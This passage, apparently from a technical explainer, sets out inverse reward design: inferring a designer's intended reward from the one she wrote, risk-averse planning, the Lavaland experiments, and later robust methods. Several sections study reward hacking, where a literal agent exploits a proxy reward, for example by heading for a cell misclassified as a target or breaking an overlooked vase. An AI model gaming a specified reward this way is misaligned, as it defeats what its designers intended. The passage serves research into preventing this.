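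But Alice only chose a reward that led to good behavior on dirt and grass. A reward that also heavily penalized lava would have led to the same behavior in that environment, so she may have wanted the robot to avoid lava. A robot that knows which environment she had in mind can therefore treat her reward as good evidence about dirt and grass, but as little evidence about anything else.

### Interpreting a reward in context

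People interpret remarks in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Mathematical models of it start with a literal listener, who considers only what the words mean. The speaker chooses words that will convey her meaning to this listener. A pragmatic listener then works out which meanings would have led her to choose those words. In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker, an agent that simply maximizes the specified reward is the literal listener, and an agent that infers the intended reward is the pragmatic listener.

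*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water." The robot could comply by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so doing nothing would be a mistake.

A speaker has a reason to choose "all" over "some" only because the listener would understand something different. Alice had no such reason to write a lava penalty, because it would have changed nothing in an environment without lava. Its absence therefore doesn't show what she thinks of lava.

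Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers the intended reward from behavior. The agent watches a person demonstrate a task and looks for rewards under which the person's actions would be close to optimal. In inverse reward design, the agent sees only the reward Alice wrote and has to work out how an agent with that reward would have behaved in the training environment.

Writing a reward can be easier than demonstrating a task. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out that nobody could operate a seven-joint robot arm by controlling its motors directly. A designer who writes a reward can leave the motor commands to a planning algorithm. He adds that inverse reward design further reduces the designer's work, because the reward has to produce the right behavior in only one environment.

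### The reward design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the reward design problem, which Singh and colleagues formalized in 2010. A designer knows the intended reward r* but has to give the agent a specified reward r̃, chosen from the rewards she could write. She expects the agent to work in a training environment M̃ and has a model of how it will behave there under each reward. She wants to choose the reward that produces the best behavior according to r*.

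Singh and colleagues were interested in agents with limited abilities. The best reward for such an agent may differ from the intended reward even if the designer makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a designer with limited abilities, who may choose the wrong reward. The inverse problem is to recover the intended reward from her choice:

| Component | Reward design | Inverse reward design |
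|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | The designer knows it | The agent infers it |
| Training environment | Known | Known |
| Rewards the designer could write | Known | Known |
| Model of the agent's behavior | Known | Known |
| Specified reward | The designer chooses it | The agent observes it |

The agent also needs a set of possible intended rewards and a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each before it considers the specified reward.

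### A model of the designer

To draw conclusions from Alice's choice, the agent needs to know how likely she would have been to make it under each intended reward. Let w* be the weights of the intended reward and w̃ the weights she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

where ξ is the agent's behavior in the training environment when it follows w̃, and E stands for the average over the ways it might behave. The intended reward therefore scores the behavior that the specified reward produces. The better that behavior is, the more likely Alice is to write the reward, and the probability rises exponentially.

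The number β represents the designer's competence. At β = 0 she chooses a reward at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to choose one that leads to the best behavior available.

Alice also expects the agent to perform well but not perfectly. In her model, the probability of each course of behavior ξ is proportional to exp(w̃ᵀφ(ξ)), so the agent usually chooses behavior that scores well under the specified reward.

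Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. One takes six steps, three of them on grass, and the other takes eight steps on dirt. Each step costs 1 point. Alice can write a reward that ignores grass or one that also subtracts 2 points for every grass cell. For simplicity, assume the robot always takes the route with the higher score. It crosses the grass under the first reward and stays on the dirt under the second.

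Alice writes the second reward. If she really does mind each grass cell by 2 points, the dirt route is worth −8 to her and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the probability that she would write the grass penalty is

e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 98%

If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is still worth −8 but the grass route is worth −6. She would then write the penalty only by mistake, with a probability of about 12%.

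With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that predicts which of two clips a judge will prefer. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of feedback fit the same pattern, in which a person chooses from a set of options that each correspond to some behavior. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviors the person could have shown. In inverse reward design, they are all the rewards the designer could have written, each corresponding to the behavior it would produce in training.

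*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the specified reward as a random approximation of an unknown intended reward, but it assumes less about how the two are related, requiring only that, for a given intended reward, the specified reward does not depend on the environment the agent faces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect the specified reward to behavior in a particular training environment, which lets the agent work out which weights it can trust.

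### From the designer's choice to a posterior

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around. If φ̃ is the list of average features that the specified reward produces in training, the posterior probability of a candidate w for the intended weights is

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)] · P(w)

Z̃(w) = Σ exp(β wᵀφᵥ)

P(w) is the prior. The sum covers every reward v that the designer could have written, and φᵥ is the list of average features that v produces in training. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral.

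If Alice was equally likely beforehand to mind grass or not, the probability that she minds it is now 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%. It would be 77% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 2, because a higher β means a more competent designer, whose choice is stronger evidence.

The normalizing term Z̃(w) corrects for candidate rewards that score everything highly. If a candidate adds 100 points to both routes, the top of the fraction becomes e¹⁰⁰ times larger, although Alice would have had no more reason to write the grass penalty. Z̃(w) grows by the same factor, so the bonus has no effect on the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to the features of every course of behavior in training leaves the posterior unchanged.

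The term also makes the posterior depend on which other rewards Alice could have written. If she could have chosen grass weights of 0, −1, −2 or −3, three of the four would have sent the robot along the dirt. A designer who didn't mind grass would then be more likely to choose one of those three by accident, so the probability that Alice minds grass falls from 89% to 77%. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes this set of options, so the agent may assume the wrong set and learn a worse reward.

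### Why the normalizing term is expensive

To compute each term of Z̃(w), the agent has to solve a planning problem to find how it would behave in the training environment under the reward v. The grass example requires only two plans, but with three features, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, there are 9,261 possible rewards, and with ten features there are nearly 17 trillion.

Bayes' rule also involves a second sum, over the possible intended rewards, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to 100%. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that this sum requires no additional planning, because once the agent knows what behavior each specified reward produces, it can score that behavior under any number of intended rewards. The two sums are easy to confuse. In the reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* released by NIPS (2017), one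 reviewer at first objected that the computationally demanding integral should run over intended rewards instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sample of N rewards, w₀ to w_{N−1}:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β wᵀφ_w) + Σ exp(β wᵀφᵢ)

Here φᵢ lists the features that result from optimizing the sampled reward wᵢ, and φ_w lists those that result from optimizing the candidate w. The agent computes each φᵢ only once, so each further candidate requires just one new plan.

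The researchers found experimentally that including the candidate in the sample helped. Hadfield-Menell explains in his thesis that the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials, and no achievable behavior scores higher under w than the one produced by optimizing w. Suppose the sample in the grass example contains only the reward that ignores grass. For the candidate that penalizes grass, the sampled sum is then e⁻¹², which gives Alice's choice an impossible "probability" of about 55. Including the candidate adds the missing e⁻⁸ and gives the correct probability of 98%.

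The other approximation replaces the sum over rewards with one over courses of behavior:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β

The evidence for a candidate is then exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w), which can also be written as

[exp(wᵀφ̃) / ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The expression in brackets comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and gives the probability that a person with intended weights w would demonstrate behavior with features φ̃. Since the probabilities of independent demonstrations multiply, raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β identical demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave in training under the reward Alice specified, then infers her intended reward as if she had demonstrated that behavior β times. It uses a larger β when it believes she is more competent.

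With β = 2, the approximation using two pretend demonstrations of the dirt route gives a 98.5% probability that Alice minds grass, while the exact formula gives 98.2%. The results are close because each route corresponds to one reward that Alice could have written. They can differ more when many rewards lead to the same route, since the exact formula counts that route once for each reward and the approximation counts it once in total.

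### The weights that training leaves open

The agent can now work out what Alice's reward implies about lava. Suppose it starts out considering intended weights of 0, −10 and +10 per lava cell equally likely. The positive weight is included because the agent knows only that the terrain is new, and Alice might want it to go there. The table again uses β = 1, and the lava rows assume that Alice's intended weight for each grass cell is −2.

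| Candidate intended weight | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance that Alice writes her reward | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass 0 | −8 | −6 | 12% | 1/2 | 11% |
| Grass −2 | −8 | −12 | 98% | 1/2 | 89% |
| Lava 0 | −8 | −12 | 98% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lava −10 | −8 | −12 | 98% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lava +10 | −8 | −12 | 98% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two candidate weights for grass rank the routes differently, so Alice's choice helps the agent distinguish between them. Neither route touches lava, so all three candidate weights for lava add zero to the reward of either route. Her reward is therefore equally likely under all three, and each keeps its probability of one third.

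A more competent designer would not change this result. With β = 100, the agent would be practically certain about grass but would still give each lava weight a probability of one third. The zero that Alice wrote for lava is also not evidence that she intended a weight of zero. One objection to this model is that the three probabilities would stay the same even if she had written a lava penalty on purpose.

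For lava, the posterior is the same as the prior. An agent that began 98% certain that lava was harmless would still be 98% certain after reading Alice's reward. A NIPS reviewer asked how to choose the prior and remarked that there would be no universal answer. The choice matters most for novel side effects, such as driving through lava, because the specified reward contains no information that could correct a poor prior.

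The agent can learn about lava if Alice designs a reward for an environment that contains it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the model to several training environments, each with its own specified reward, and estimates one intended reward from all of these rewards. Suppose that in a second environment, the six-step route crosses one lava cell instead of grass, and Alice writes a reward that sends the robot along the eight-step dirt route. The probability of the −10 weight then rises from 33% to 89%, and the +10 weight becomes extremely unlikely. However, Alice has to think of lava before she can include it in a training environment.

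A preference can also remain uncertain when the relevant feature does occur in training. Mindermann and colleagues describe an assistant that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward is based only on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. After she adds a penalty for layovers, it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she stops there and forgets about overnight flights. The assistant later buys her a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want. Overnight flights were available in training, but her reward shows only that the nonstop flight was the best choice there. Mindermann and colleagues remark that even a person would struggle to tell from this whether she would pay more to fly during the day.

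The same reasoning applies when two measurements agree in training and disagree later. Suppose a robot has two sensors that each classify cells as grass, dirt or target, and that they always agree in training. Alice's reward uses only the first sensor, with 10 points for a target and −2 for grass. If she had put these weights on the second sensor, or split them equally between the two, the robot would have behaved identically, so it considers all three versions equally likely if they were equally likely beforehand. It then encounters a new kind of cell that the first sensor classifies as a target and the second as grass. This cell is worth 10 points if the first sensor is the right one to use, −2 if the second is, and 4 if the weights are split. A real target is worth 10 points in all three cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this setup to represent reward hacking. A robot that takes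 Alice's reward literally would value the new cell as much as a real target and might go to whichever was closer, while a robot with the posterior can tell that only the real target is certain to be worth 10 points.

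## From uncertainty about the reward to cautious behavior

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. After reading Alice's reward, the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. If it then picks the path with the highest average reward, it may still drive into the lava.

### Why averaging ignores the uncertainty

Suppose each dirt cell subtracts 1 point from the reward and each lava cell adds only an unknown weight. The direct path to the target has two dirt cells and one lava cell, while the detour has seven dirt cells.

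| Lava weight | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −7 |
| 0 | −2 | −7 |
| +10 | 8 | −7 |
| Average | −2 | −7 |
| Worst case | −12 | −7 |

An agent that compares the averages crosses the lava, because −2 is better than −7. A risk-averse agent that compares the worst cases takes the detour, because −7 is better than −12.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing the average reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights:

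Σ P(w) · wᵀφ(ξ) = w̄ᵀφ(ξ)

Here w̄ is the average of the candidate weights. For lava it is 0, which is also the weight Alice wrote. The robot therefore computes a posterior and then behaves as if it had taken her reward literally. Candidates of −1,000 and +1,000 would lead to the same behavior, since they also average 0. Uncertainty affects what an averaging agent does only if the agent can learn more before it acts, like the robot that could ask about the rug.

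The robot behaves differently if it expects unfamiliar terrain to be bad. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The average lava weight is then −6 and the direct path averages −8, so even the averaging agent takes the detour. It does this whenever the average lava weight is below −5, because the detour loses five more points to dirt. A small chance of severe harm is enough to bring the average below that threshold. For example, a 1% chance of a weight of −1,000 and a 99% chance of 0 give an average of −10.

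To be cautious, the robot must therefore either be averse to risk or have a prior that unfamiliar things tend to be bad. It can't get that prior from Alice's reward, which left its probabilities for lava unchanged. Amodei and colleagues argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit them, which would justify pessimism in a home or an office but gives less support for it on open ground that nobody has arranged.

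Some methods build the aversion to risk into the probabilities. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores intermediate steps of reasoning with several reward predictions at once. It weights each prediction r in proportion to

exp(ℓ/β₁) · exp(−r/β₂)

and takes the weighted average. The term ℓ is higher for predictions from a source that better explains the training data, and a smaller β₂ gives more weight to low predictions. If the robot used this formula for the direct path, with equal values of ℓ and β₂ = 10, the three equal probabilities would become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The path would score about −7.8, so the robot would take the detour.

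These numbers are close to the pessimistic prior above, but they come from a formula that shifts weight toward the lowest prediction for whatever the agent is evaluating, not from a belief about lava. The formula does this even for terrain the agent has good reason to expect will be pleasant.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on risk aversion. Their agent draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest reward under any of them is as high as possible:

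ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The probabilities affect this choice only by influencing which weights end up in the sample. If the agent assigns a probability of 1% to a lava weight of −10, a sample of 50 includes that weight about 39% of the time and a sample of 500 about 99% of the time. An agent with the larger sample will usually be more cautious than one with the smaller sample, even though both have the same beliefs.

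A mildly risk-averse agent could subtract a penalty for variance from the average reward, or average only over the worst half of the cases. With equal probabilities for the three lava weights, the direct path scores −8.7 over its worst half, so the robot still goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the comparison of such rules to later work.

They did compare two ways of taking the worst case. The formula above applies one sampled reward to the whole path. The alternative takes the worst case separately at each step:

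ξ* = argmax_ξ Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(sₜ)

Suppose the direct path now has two dirt cells, one lava cell and one cell of ice, which is also unfamiliar. The agent has drawn two rewards:

| Sampled reward | Lava | Ice | Whole path, including dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +4 | −8 |
| B | +4 | −10 | −8 |

The worst case for the whole path is −8. The per-step calculation uses reward A for the lava and reward B for the ice, which gives −22. If the detour has twelve dirt cells, the whole-path agent crosses the lava and the ice while the per-step agent walks around them.

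The per-step score can never exceed the whole-path score, because it takes the lowest value at each step separately. It is also less realistic, because it can combine penalties that no single sampled reward contains. Yet it was substantially more robust in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, and the choice between the two scores affected the results more than any other part of the planning method they compared.

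They suspect that sampling is the reason. For a whole path, a single sampled reward must contain a bad weight for every dangerous terrain on it. The per-step version also needs a bad weight for each terrain, but these can come from different samples. Suppose a path crosses four unfamiliar terrains, each with a bad weight in a third of the posterior, independently of the others. With ten samples, the chance that at least one has a bad weight for all four terrains is 12%, while the chance that each terrain has a bad weight in at least one sample is 93%. The extra conservatism of the per-step version thus makes up for bad combinations that a small sample misses.

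Taking the worst case separately for each cell also makes planning easier, because the agent can give every cell its lowest sampled value and then use an ordinary planning algorithm. The worst case over a whole path doesn't break down into a reward for each state, so it requires a different technique based on linear programming.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Unlike averaging, worst-case planning has the weakness that its results depend on where each feature's zero is set. So far, the lava feature has been the number of lava cells the robot crosses, which is 1 for the original direct path and 0 for the seven-cell detour. If the designer subtracts 1 from this feature, it becomes 0 for the direct path and −1 for the detour, but the two paths still differ by one lava cell.

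| Lava weight | Direct path | Detour | Direct path, new count | Detour, new count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −7 | −2 | 3 |
| 0 | −2 | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| +10 | 8 | −7 | −2 | −17 |
| Worst case | −12 | −7 | −2 | −17 |

Under each lava weight, the gap between the paths stays the same, so the averaging agent chooses as it did before. But the worst-case agent reverses its decision and crosses the lava, because the worst case for crossing is now −2 and the worst case for the other path is −17.

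More generally, if the designer happens to count features so that one action scores 0 under every candidate reward, the worst-case agent takes that action unless another one beats it under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that rewards are relative and need something to be compared with. Their agent subtracts a reference value cᵢ, computed separately for each sampled reward:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ [wᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ]

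"Inverse Reward Design" tests three reference points. One is the starting state, which is assigned a value of 0 under every candidate reward function. If the robot starts on dirt, other dirt cells are also worth 0, and a lava cell is worth −9, +1 or +11, depending on the candidate. The robot avoids lava because its worst case is −9. Staying at the start always scores 0, so the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure about every way forward.

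This works badly if the starting state is unfamiliar. Suppose the robot starts on carpet, a surface it has never encountered, and considers the same three weights for it. Staying on the carpet is worth 0 by definition, while stepping onto ordinary dirt is worth 9, −1 or −11. The robot treats the dirt as the risk and stays on the carpet.

Another reference point is the robot's behavior in the training environment. In this case cᵢ = wᵢᵀφ̃, where φ̃ lists the average features that Alice's reward produced in training. If the robot stayed on dirt in training, dirt is worth 0 wherever the robot starts, and the carpet's worst case is −9. So the robot steps off the carpet and tries to behave as it would have in training.

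The remaining option compares a path with the other paths available under the same candidate reward:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ

Subtracting this value turns a path's reward into the logarithm of the probability that a mostly optimal agent would choose it. Suppose the direct path and the detour are the only options. If lava has a weight of −10, the direct path scores about −5 because it is five points worse than the detour. If lava has a weight of +10, the detour scores about −15 because it misses a large bonus. The robot crosses the lava because the direct path's worst score, about −5, is better than the detour's, about −15.

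Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared reference points and found substantial differences between them, with training behavior working best. They think it did well because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like one it would have taken in training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues note that choosing a risk-averse policy for inverse reward design roughly corresponds to choosing the baseline for an impact penalty. Both methods can use the starting state as the baseline. Training behavior resembles the conservative policy that Amodei and colleagues suggested. Leike and colleagues warn that a baseline of doing nothing causes problems when doing nothing has bad results. A self-driving car that stops whenever the road surface looks unfamiliar has a similar problem in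 the fast lane of a motorway.

Doing nothing is more acceptable where people already manage well without the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a coding agent that an electricity company might use to maintain its power grid software. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps whatever value its current, human-run system provides. An agent can't tell from its uncertainty about the reward whether its situation is like the car's or the coding agent's, so someone has to choose the reference point to suit the setting.

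### The Lavaland experiments

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on Alice's robot in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Neighboring cells tended to have the same terrain. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared their agent with one that took the specified reward literally.

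In the simplest setting, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training. Another setting used the two sensors from the earlier example. Suppose the sensors disagree about a new cell two steps away, a real target is nine steps away, and each step subtracts 1 point. The new cell may be worth 10, 4 or −2. After the steps are subtracted, it is worth 2 on average, while the real target is worth 1. An agent that maximizes average reward goes to the new cell. A risk-averse agent goes to the real target, because the new cell is worth −4 in the worst case.

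In both settings, the agent with the posterior entered the lava or the misleading cells less often than the literal agent. The paper presents the rates only as bar charts.

A real-world robot is unlikely to have a feature for a terrain nobody thought of, so in two harder settings the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain labels. Each terrain produced its own range of numbers, and lava produced numbers unlike those of the other three. The specified reward was designed to give 1 point for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

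The robot can avoid lava without having a category for it. As a simplified example, suppose the robot observes each terrain as two numbers, always (1, 0) for dirt and (1, 1) for lava. If the second number is 0 for every familiar terrain, Alice's choice doesn't determine its weight, just as it didn't determine the weight of a separate lava feature. A risk-averse robot therefore goes around the lava.

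The researchers specified the robot's reward in two ways. In one version, they fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. This function assigned lava an arbitrary value, so the literal agent had no reason to avoid it. The agent with the posterior did about as well as it did in the other version, where it had separate terrain features.

All the agents did worse in the other version, where a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. The classifier had to give lava one of these familiar labels, and it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell on a map as a target. The literal agent would then head for that cell. The agent with the posterior still worked from the 50 numbers, but it had to use a reward linear in those numbers to explain behavior that was based on the classifier's labels. If the robot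 had received only the labels, it could not have distinguished lava labeled as a target from a real target, and no amount of uncertainty about the weights would have protected it.

The experiments show that the method can work, but not how much of the effect comes from the posterior and how much from risk aversion, because the researchers didn't test an agent that computed the posterior and then averaged over it. They also chose the planning method by comparing alternatives on versions of the two simpler settings, which may have made the results there look somewhat better.

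Another missing comparison is with a robot that avoids every kind of cell it hasn't seen before. It would also stay out of the lava, without inferring what Alice meant. The posterior should be more useful than this rule when something is familiar but the designer's choice reveals little about it. In Mindermann and colleagues' travel assistant example, overnight flights appeared in training, so a novelty test would not flag them. The assistant's posterior would still show that Alice might dislike them, and a risk-averse assistant would pay a little more for a daytime flight.

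### The cost of avoiding the unfamiliar

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good things as well as bad ones. If it came across a giant pot of gold that Alice had never considered, it would walk around the gold just as it walks around lava, because it is equally uncertain about both until it learns more.

In the path example, the effect of this caution depends on the weight of the unfamiliar cell. If the weight is −10, taking the detour saves the robot 5 points. If it is 0, the detour loses 5 points, and if it is +10, the detour loses 15. When the three weights are equally likely, caution loses 5 points on average, so the robot gives up some average reward for protection against the worst case. The lava measure would not detect that loss, because a robot that stood still on a dirt cell would touch no lava and get a perfect score.

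Averaging with an accurate prior avoids this loss. The robot would walk around terrain that is probably harmful and cross terrain that is probably harmless or useful. But averaging depends on getting the probabilities right, whereas worst-case planning only requires the sample to include a reward that penalizes the harm. Missing the gold may also be only a temporary mistake, because Alice can send the robot back later, which she can't do if lava has destroyed it. Mindermann and colleagues reduce the need for caution by having the agent question the designer.

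How much caution hinders the agent also depends on how much of the world is unfamiliar. If 5% of cells are unfamiliar and scattered at random, a path of 20 cells has a 64% chance of crossing at least one, though there will often be a clear path nearby. If half the cells are unfamiliar, there may be no clear path.

One response is to adjust the agent's caution as it works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. An action that affects many of these rewards probably has a large effect on the intended reward too. The original method uses a fixed penalty strength, but this version calibrates the strength during use and comes with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. A designer then has to choose an acceptable violation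 rate instead of a penalty strength, and the rate may be easier to explain to the people affected.

### Larger environments and language models

Researchers have since treated the specified reward as uncertain in other problems. The multi-environment method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* plans with samples from its posterior. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) presents a related method that treats the designer's current reward as uncertain and shows her environments where it might fail while she is still working on it. In a simplified driving task, this method made the car's behavior in held-out environments improve more quickly.

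In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) keep the worst-case planning but don't compute a posterior. Their agent considers every reward that has a given correlation r with the specified reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. The reference policy is an existing behavior that the agent should improve on. It serves as the reference point because all candidate rewards have the same average and spread under it, so it gets the same score whichever candidate is right.

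The worst case over all these rewards has a simple formula. Apart from constants, the agent maximizes

r · E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R̃]²)

E[R̃] is the agent's average specified reward, scaled so that the reward has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. χ² measures how much the states the agent visits and the actions it takes differ from those of the reference policy. At r = 1 the penalty disappears and the agent maximizes only the specified reward. The penalty's weight relative to the reward is about 0.5 at r = 0.9 and 3.2 at r = 0.3.

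Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time on lava and the agent spends 20%. If they otherwise behave alike, χ² is about 3.6. If the reference policy never touches lava, any time the agent spends there makes χ² infinite, because the correlation places no limit on how bad lava could be. Both lava and the pot of gold are then completely off limits.

Liu and colleagues prove that the agent improves on the reference policy by at least the amount in the formula, measured in units of the intended reward's spread, if the intended reward is among the candidates and the agent never does anything the reference policy would never do. If the value is negative, the guarantee only limits how much worse the agent can do than the reference policy.

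They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management, a small grid world and the training of a language model on human feedback. In the language-model test, the specified reward was based on a model with 70 million parameters, and the intended reward on one with 8 billion. Across the tests, their agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with an earlier method, which penalizes departures from the reference policy but doesn't compute the worst case. The agents also remained competitive on the intended reward.

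An agent trained to maximize the worst-case score has an advantage on that score, so another test is more informative. For traffic and the pandemic, the researchers sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlation levels. The basic version of their method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance across a wide range of these levels.

The pandemic test most closely resembles a side effect from an omitted feature. Its specified reward covered infections, the strictness of restrictions and how abruptly they changed, while the intended reward also included political cost, weighted as heavily as infections. Liu and colleagues worried that considering every correlated reward would make the agent too cautious, so they designed a second version that considered only weighted sums of known features. When they evaluated both versions with features missing from training, the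 basic version's scores fell only slightly, while the restricted version's scores declined more. Listing the relevant features avoids some needless caution but removes protection against harms not on the list.

The designer also has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They trained agents with several values of r and kept the value with the best worst-case score. The r they kept was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for blood glucose.

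The tests provide less evidence about completely unfamiliar situations. When an agent did something that the reference policy never did, the researchers left that run out of the worst-case score and reported separately how often this happened. Training the network that estimates χ² more thoroughly greatly reduced such behavior. In the pandemic and glucose tests, the network detected no unfamiliar situations, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. If the network misses a new hazard such as lava, the agent won't avoid it for being unfamiliar.

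## When inverse reward design fails, and asking the designer

Inverse reward design keeps Alice's robot out of the lava because lava never appeared in the training environment, which left its weight in the reward uncertain. If a hazard did appear there and Alice overlooked it, the method has the opposite effect. Krakovna and colleagues object that the method assumes the specified reward is correct for the training environment, so it doesn't prevent side effects that the reward already causes there.

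### An oversight read as approval

Suppose that the training room contains a vase. Crossing the room through the vase costs 3 points and going around it costs 5. The intended reward also subtracts either 0 or 10 points for a broken vase, and the robot considers both equally likely. Alice could have written a reward that produces either path, but she forgets about the vase and writes one that sends the robot through it. With β = 1, the chance that she would write this reward is

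e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 88% if the intended penalty is 0

e⁻¹³ / (e⁻¹³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.034% if the intended penalty is 10

Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the 10-point penalty from 50% to about 0.04%. The model assumes that Alice judges the robot's behavior in training by everything she cares about, including vases. Under that assumption, someone who minded a broken vase would almost never have written this reward, so the robot treats her mistake as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases. Risk-averse planning offers little protection, because a sample of 100 rewards from this posterior has only about a 4% chance of including the penalty.

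The robot also becomes more confident as the overlooked harm gets worse. Each row of the table compares one possible penalty with a penalty of 0, again starting from equal probabilities:

| Penalty if Alice minds | Chance that she writes a reward ignoring the vase | Probability that she minds, given that reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 23% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.034% | 0.04% |

Krakovna and colleagues slightly overstate the assumption, since the model only requires the designer to be approximately right. With β = 0.1, which represents a much less competent designer, the probability of the 10-point penalty falls only to 36%. But the robot then learns less from everything else Alice wrote. In the earlier example with grass and dirt, the probability that she minds grass would be 57% instead of 89%.

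### Rewards, features and errors outside the model

The intended reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it probably wouldn't be if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue color values and considered only weighted sums of them. Suppose targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow light mixes red and green, so every weighted sum makes a target worth as much as lava and grass together. If the robot has learned that a target is worth 10 points and grass −2, lava has to be worth 12. The robot would then prefer lava to the target, and risk aversion wouldn't stop it because every remaining candidate gives lava the higher reward.

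Mindermann and colleagues observed this kind of false confidence in a simulation where the intended reward depended partly on products of features. An agent that considered only weighted sums of features became fairly certain of its conclusions but did badly in new environments, while one that also considered products did well. A designer can therefore relax the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of the features by widening the set of candidate rewards, though the agent then has more weights to learn.

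More candidates don't help if the robot's features don't distinguish a hazard from familiar terrain. In Lavaland, lava at least produced unusual measurements. A robot whose sensors can't tell thin ice from solid ground would get no such warning, so it needs better sensors.

The designer's mistakes also have to fit the model's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly treats errors as independent, and they leave systematic biases to future work. If Alice designs a reward for a second room with the same layout and forgets the vase again, the model counts this as new evidence. The probability that she minds drops to about one in seven million, even though both omissions have the same cause.

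A model of the designer could allow for blind spots. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice never thinks about vases when she writes rewards, even if she minds when one breaks. The probability of the 10-point penalty is then 17% after the first room and still 17% after the second. A risk-averse robot with a reasonably large sample would go around the vase. An averaging robot would still break it, since the expected penalty of 1.7 points is less than the 2 points saved. Someone would also have to estimate how often designers overlook things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had no data on this because they didn't study human designers.

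Each inference requires repeated planning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck. This planning is manageable in a small grid, but not for an agent that needs weeks of training for every reward it considers. They suggest using agents that plan only approximately.

### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually adjust one reward until it works in all their training environments, and a change that corrects the robot's behavior in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan avoid this by combining the evidence from a separate reward for each environment:

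P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Here w̃ᵢ is the reward written for environment M̃ᵢ. Each reward only has to produce good behavior in its own environment, so the assumption that Krakovna and colleagues criticize is easier to satisfy.

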